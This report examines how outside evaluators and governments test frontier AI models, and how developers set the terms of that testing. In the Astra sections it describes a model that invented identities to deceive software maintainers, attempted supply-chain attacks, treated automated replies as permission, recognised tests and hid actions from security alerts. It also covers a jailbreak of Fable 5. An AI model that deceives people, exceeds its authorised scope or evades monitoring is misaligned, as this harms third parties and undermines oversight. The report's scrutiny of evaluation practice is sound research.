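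Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, trying to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and made harmless contributions first to win their trust. It often asked the user for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

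According to OpenAI, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, and gave a higher rate. Citing that account, Help Net Security reported that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

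OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and disclosed the findings in the system card that day. OpenAI's short launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), left them out and described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for similarly leaving out independent findings that undercut its picture of a much better-behaved model.

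OpenAI based its confidence on its own tests. In one, models worked on very hard hacking tasks with a vulnerable system nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack that system in 59.6% of cases and Astra in none, according to results OpenAI added to the card later in September. In UK AISI's test, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results may be right. OpenAI's forbidden target was an internal server, while UK AISI's targets were software projects on a simulated internet, and a model might respect one kind of boundary but not the other. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The conflict between the tests was a reason to investigate further, and UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments. Without a legal duty to respond, OpenAI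 could decide alone which evidence to give more weight and whether to wait for the follow-up results.

There are two good reasons not to treat the release as reckless. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and it acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards were designed to stop them. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of its real-world behavior.

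OpenAI's precaution against the remaining risk was new monitoring, which can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI traced this system to its experience of using Astra inside the company, not to UK AISI's test. UK AISI also had doubts about monitoring. It found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for Sol. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less evidence there is for a monitor that reads its reasoning. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it ran out of time to test whether the model could do so in practice.

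In several of OpenAI's own tests, monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage. But in another test, OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, and the model sometimes avoided the alert that would have paged the security team.

Apollo Research also tested Astra, over three days. In one task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo declined to draw much from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, because the testing period was short and because, in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to think, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo found no reason to stop the release, but it said that its results provided little evidence either way. Without a law requiring clearer evidence, a developer can release a model after an inconclusive evaluation.

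UK AISI published its next large result after the model was on sale. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had strong protections and no deliberately planted weakness. The models received an objective but no method, and they devised experiments and built their own tools during the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

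OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The company replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking and required an extra security review for wider access. The institute had disabled the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A fault in its set-up also gave the models an easier starting point than it had intended. The result therefore shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer can make it do. OpenAI already restricted models with this kind of ability, so it is hard to say that the company ignored a warning. But network operators could have used the information before the model went on sale.

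### Promises made in advance

A developer's safety framework is supposed to settle some of how it will respond to a bad result before anyone sees one. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs safeguards even for use inside OpenAI, which is why the company had to restrict its own staff's use of Astra before the launch. OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

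Individual tests are tied less strictly to these levels. For biological risks, OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached High, each with an "indicative" threshold. One is a set of questions about problems in virology experiments. Its threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts, and Astra scored 56%. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, though on one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

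For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests and added three new ones. Astra scored below the threshold on every test, old and new. OpenAI gave sensible reasons for the change. For instance, some early versions of the model had worked out part of the answer to one retired test from the name of a file setting. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts about the new thresholds. Still, it chose the tests, set the preliminary thresholds, and expects to change both as it learns more. This is reasonable science, but OpenAI's promise to act when a model crosses a threshold is weak because OpenAI can also change the threshold.

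The judgement about safeguards is even looser. OpenAI acknowledged that a Critical model might cause harm on its own initiative, and that preventing this would take "a high standard of model alignment". UK AISI's supply-chain test was about this danger. But OpenAI did not publish what rate of unsanctioned attacks would fail the standard. It also promised not to let its ability to monitor models decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that they are aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it.

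The AI Security Institute would prefer shared thresholds fixed in advance. It thinks governments should have a significant role in setting them, and 27 countries and the European Union recognised such a role at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit promised more. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. This is a strict if-then commitment, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model is below them, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

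Competition puts the most pressure on such promises, and two developers account for it in theirs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made the announcement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

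Anthropic changed its promise more fundamentally. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

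Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the world could be less safe. The argument has some force, since a rival may sell a similar model anyway. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure may also be worse than none, because other people rely on it.

The obvious reply is that the pledge was meant for those conditions. A developer is most tempted to go ahead with weak safeguards when the race is close, and the new policy allows Anthropic to do so. With a comfortable lead, a developer could pause without falling behind and might not need a promise to make it do so. The change also weakens the case for relying on outside tests. A result showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate would once have triggered a public commitment to stop. Now the consequences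 depend partly on how well Anthropic's competitors are doing, which no test of the model can measure.

Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview about two months after dropping the pledge. OpenAI restricted Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 when it could have used its clause about rivals. Developers sometimes do more than they promised, but they can also decide to do less, and outsiders can't reliably predict which they will do.

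### The cases by cost and source

Alfour's claim is false if stronger safeguards count as constraining a model. It is nearly true of models that a developer blocked or postponed, since the only possible example that depends on an outsider's finding is a snapshot that Anthropic might never have released anyway. The costs in the table are rough judgements, and the table can't include findings that neither side published.

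| Cost to the developer | Case | Source of the decisive result | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ChatGPT Agent, two security flaws (2025) | Outsider: CAISI, after release | Fixed them within one business day |
| Low | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological safeguards (2025) | Outsider: UK AISI | Changed the products, enforcement and classifiers |
| Low | ChatGPT Agent, attempts to get past protections (2025) | Outside researchers recruited by OpenAI | Made fixes before release |
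| Low to moderate | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, misuse filters (2025) | Outsiders: CAISI and UK AISI | Changed the filters and their architecture |
| Low | GPT-5.5, universal jailbreak (2026) | Outsider: UK AISI | Changed the safeguards and released without the institute's confirmation |
| Probably low | Claude Opus 4, early snapshot (2025) | Outsider: Apollo Research, though Anthropic may have replaced the snapshot anyway | Corrected the training and released a later version |
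| High | Claude Mythos Preview, hacking ability (2026) | Developer, as far as anyone has reported | Offered it only to selected organisations |
| High | GPT-6 Astra, hacking ability (2026) | Developer, shortly after an accident in its own testing | Restricted the riskiest abilities and added monitoring |
| High, perhaps for only a few weeks | GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding its authorised scope (2026) | Developer, according to press reports | Shelved the planned release |
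| None known | GPT-6 Astra, simulated supply-chain attacks (2026) | Outsider: UK AISI | Disclosed the finding and released the model, with monitoring developed for other reasons |
| Unclear | GPT-6.2 Astra, attack on a simulated company network (2026) | Outsider: UK AISI, published after release | Released it with stricter safeguards, without saying whether the test had influenced them |

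## What happens to outside testing when developers set its terms?

Where audits are not required, the developer decides how long an outside evaluator gets with a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had only a short time with GPT-6 Astra. The developer also decides whether to invite an evaluator at all, what the evaluator may see, and often what it may publish. These terms can weaken the findings of even a skilled and honest evaluator.

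### Whether anyone tests the model

A developer can avoid unwelcome findings by not inviting outside testers. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card mentioned no safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run some and kept the results private, but outsiders had no way to know. Transformer thought this model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and worried more about later ones. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so users can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall a dangerous model.

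METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of several DeepSeek models done without DeepSeek's involvement. Outsiders can run such tests because the models are public, but the results come too late to affect the release.

Developers can also promise access and then delay it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had still not given the British institute access to their models before launch.

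Access improved over the following year, though no law required it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. By September 2025, OpenAI had voluntary agreements with both UK AISI and CAISI. But voluntary access can also stop at short notice, as it did for UK AISI in September 2026.

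### What the evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to possible words. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to train the model further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

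An evaluator with only black-box access can't easily tell whether a model that fails a dangerous task is unable to do it, refusing, or deliberately underperforming. Access to the model's written reasoning and to a version that doesn't refuse both help, but the developer may not provide them.

Evaluators also need information about the model. For example, they can't judge a developer's own results without knowing whether it tested the ordinary model or one specially trained to reveal dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often supply little such information, and that evaluators often can't verify what they get.

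The developer may also limit which questions the evaluator considers. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model released for anyone to download, until it crossed a dangerous threshold. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI had set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR described the scope as intentionally narrow. Such a review addresses OpenAI's question, which may not be the one that worries the public most.

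Developers have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator who studies a model's filters closely learns how to get past them, and that knowledge could leak. Outsiders can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and background checks. These precautions take staff time, which is hard to spare shortly before a launch.

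### What deeper access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from access to more of a model's internal layers, compared with making more queries or having more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how many layers each probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. The table lists their three tasks.

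| Task for the simulated auditor | Models audited | Queries | Size of the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether a developer has passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access, especially to the model's early layers |
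| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

In some cases an auditor could make up for shallow access with more queries or computing power, so evaluators could bargain for those instead if a developer won't open up its model. But deeper access was decisive for detecting a developer that tampers with the evidence. Auditors therefore need it most when they have little reason to trust the developer, and a dishonest developer would be the least likely to grant it.

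When the probes had to detect kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, deeper access sometimes didn't improve their results, though more computing power still helped.

The experiment doesn't give a figure for how much access a test of a frontier model requires. None of the tasks involved hacking or biological weapons, and two of them used very small models. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained the probes, which a real auditor wouldn't. A separate experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite is closer to real alignment testing. Teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send requests did not.

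### How long the evaluator gets

In the arrangements Charnock and colleagues surveyed, the time for outside tests ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI normally allows more time than that for its automated tests alone.

When testers have too little time, they usually underestimate a model's abilities, because they need to fix faults in their own set-up and try different tools and instructions before they can see its best performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had this difficulty with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Extra time can also protect the developer, because evaluators can repeat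 a test that seems to show a danger and find that it was a false alarm.

The clearest account of how the time allowed for outside research affects the information researchers get comes from an investigation after an accident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI and the researchers first planned two days of work but extended it to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Had they kept to the original two days, they would have drawn their conclusions without those transcripts.

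Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. There was also too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of the researchers described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms come from the investigators themselves.)

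An evaluator that thinks it can't reach a sound conclusion may decline to give one. Apollo Research did this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its list of past work, *Scheming research*. Declining protects the evaluator's reputation, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from releasing the model without Apollo's assessment.

### Who decides what the public learns

When METR's staff tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, a non-disclosure agreement barred them from sharing their findings outside the companies. For the gpt-oss review two years later, METR could publish its findings, but only after OpenAI had approved the text. By late 2026, METR had better terms at Anthropic. The company could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

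METR used these terms in a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR received internal data on training and unreleased models, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

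Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies speed up too, adding to the risks that worried METR.

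His argument is reasonable, and better contracts can't entirely solve the problem it raises. The facts that show how dangerous a company's work is may also be the ones its competitors want. A government inspector could read those facts in confidence and act on them, but a non-profit that has to keep them confidential can only ask the public to trust its report.

METR's right to publish its conclusions still mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had controlled the text, it would have had a reason to remove that second judgment.

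Other evaluators may not get the same terms. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it only removed confidential information.

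Developers also want time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include this condition. The rule is sensible for a security flaw or a jailbreak, because early publication would help attackers. But if the problem is a dangerous tendency that the developer can't quickly fix, the rule could keep customers from hearing about it until the model is on sale.

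### Who chooses and pays the tester

Developers can influence outside testing in ways that contracts don't show. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

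In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote two state bills on AI auditors, said that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She wondered what they avoid saying as a result. Her account is second-hand and names no evaluator, but it fits Apollo Research's warning that a developer free to choose its auditor can pick an undemanding one. A tester that wants the next contract can please the developer without falsifying anything, by describing an ambiguous result a little more favorably.

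Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI developers paying their own evaluators with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Researchers tried a similar change with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. A pool would end direct payments from developers to evaluators, but a developer could still refuse access to an evaluator it disliked. The pool would work better if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

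Some evaluators have adopted their own rules on conflicts of interest. METR accepts no payment for evaluating developers' models, though it does accept access and free use of the models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published an independence policy and is taking no payment for a pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing and equipment. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations. The standard's requirements include enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is supposed to test.

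These rules are a good answer to the charge that developers buy favourable results, but a weaker one to Bauer-Kahan, because even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for future access. METR refuses payment but still worried about discouraging future invitations.

### Attempts to improve the terms without a law

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for outside evaluation. The letter asks developers to give evaluators control over their own findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's safety staff. It asks evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also asks each developer to admit several groups of evaluators. This could help with the problem of repeat invitations, since a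 developer would find it harder to hide a fault by excluding one critic.

The leading developers promised much of this. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access."

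Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reported in October that the companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. METR's study at Anthropic began before the pledge, and McCandlish described it as separate from this arrangement.

According to Reuters, the developers also discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would protect trade secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare developers' practices, which Apollo Research had listed as a benefit of auditing.

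OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements cover different subjects and have different limits.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | A team of six for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
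| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training by examining the inside of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

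OpenAI is offering outside assessors more access than they have usually had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers among the resources they can receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that assessors don't get the same access as employees.

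One of the main effects of letting developers set the terms is that they can limit assessors' contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps outsiders learn what they are missing, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

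Apollo may not be able to publish what it learns in approved conversations with OpenAI employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term of their agreement that lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which discourages silent suppression, but readers still don't learn what the employee said.

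Transluce obtained some useful protections. It can request more access during the pilot, and will report publicly what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take unresolved disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. But Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which include any model OpenAI hasn't released yet. This is a serious gap for pre-deployment evaluation, because Transluce could find a problem in time to prevent harm and be allowed to tell only OpenAI and its board.

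Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They examine models, training and tests, so they are closer to evaluations than to audits of the company. He still welcomes them because OpenAI allowed them voluntarily.

Voluntary cooperation can have advantages that a legal duty might weaken. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors may then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that developers will use voluntary tests to reassure the public without trying hard to find problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. A law could address both concerns if it guaranteed basic access and publication rights and left developers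 free to offer more. For now, developers decide whether to give the extra access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

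## What do governments do with results when no AI testing law exists?

Government institutes test models on voluntary terms, as private evaluators do, but they report to ministers, who can act on a worrying result in ways that a non-profit can't. A government can strengthen its own computer networks, press the developer in private, or use a law written for some other purpose. The US government used such a law in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew its two newest models within hours.

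### What the institutes may do

UK AISI gathers evidence about AI risks, informs government decisions and suggests fixes to developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It can also publish findings, within limits. The government announced the institute's first trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* and presented the report as data for decision makers, not as policy advice. When a parliamentarian asked which developers had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan replied in another answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests. The public therefore can't always find out whether the institute tested a model or what it found.

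The institute can't compel access or stop a release, and it has almost no one to refer a case to. At a hearing in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which British regulators could block a risky AI system before deployment (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He gave one example, a set of legal conditions on automated decision-making. In most other areas, he said, regulators wait until a product is released to check whether it complies with the law.

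CAISI is in a similar position. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and it can run tests in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

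CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on still-unreleased models. NIST expected the agreements to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements". It didn't mention any power to delay a release or say how many of the evaluations had led a developer to change anything.

### The June order and the September accord

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to give the federal government access to new models before release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that officials might not block a model no matter what they found, and that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She also distrusted a plan to let industry executives help design the process.

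President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme and a clearinghouse where government agencies pool information about software vulnerabilities. Four weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse. It also offered the government more early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

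By September, US government review of new AI models had apparently become routine. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed official who said review was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The official didn't say whether the policy came from the June order.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would only be breaking a public promise. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Five days later, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,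 to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Companies now have an official to answer to, but the appointment doesn't give him the power to penalize them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Hatheway's objection was valid for the voluntary reviews. But ten days after the June order, the government used a different law to impose a severe consequence in response to a test result.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

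The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. This directive barred every foreign national from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 that evening.

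On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100, including federal agencies. By then Anthropic was working on a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and CAISI tested the safeguards with and without the classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

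Outsiders can confirm the main dates, but much of the rest depends on what Anthropic has said.

| Question | Anthropic's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the government act? | It had learned of the Amazon report, which described a narrow bypass | The administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove |
| What did it tell Anthropic? | The letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence | None: Anthropic's account alone |
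| How dangerous was the bypass? | Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration | None: Anthropic's account alone |
| How good is the new safeguard? | It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong | None: Anthropic's account alone |
| Why did the controls end? | Anthropic had worked with the government on the new safeguard | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests |

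The models that matched Fable 5's demonstration included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have done the same work with models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic was testing its own product, at a time when it badly wanted the controls lifted.

The government may also have been worried about something the comparison doesn't cover. Fable 5 is built on the same model as Mythos 5, so a more complete bypass would have given any customer the abilities that Anthropic reserved for trusted partners. When outsiders find one gap within days of a launch, an official can reasonably fear a wider one, even if the first reveals nothing new. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. The administration's public explanation was too general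 to show whether it had reasoned this way.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier, which fixes something the company considered a borderline case, also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

### What can be learned from one case

The suspension shows that a government can act on a test result without a testing law. The government used its general power over exports, and Anthropic complied the same day. The company lost nearly three weeks of Fable 5 sales, far more than any outside evaluator has cost a developer through persuasion.

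The risk of such a loss could make developers more careful, as liability does, but only if they know which results will lead to it. In this case, nobody could have known. The government had published no threshold for Fable 5 and gave no formal notice before the directive took effect. There may have been an informal warning, since Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic also pointed out afterwards that developers and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

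Anthropic has proposed one, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A government might give more weight to the last, particularly for a product that anyone can buy. The scheme would have made this disagreement easier to see, but it wouldn't have settled who decides. Anthropic wants the eventual rules written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. It has good reason to prefer a law with a known threshold, since it has just lost its main product without warning.

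Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the directive did not mention. The directive covered everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality. A developer that could might have kept selling the model at home with the same flaw. The directive also had no effect on Kimi K2.7.

The case is weaker evidence about pre-deployment evaluation than it may seem, because the decisive result came from another company's researchers after the release. It therefore doesn't contradict Alfour's claim that no outside evaluation has constrained a model before release. There is also no public evidence that the suspension prevented an attack.

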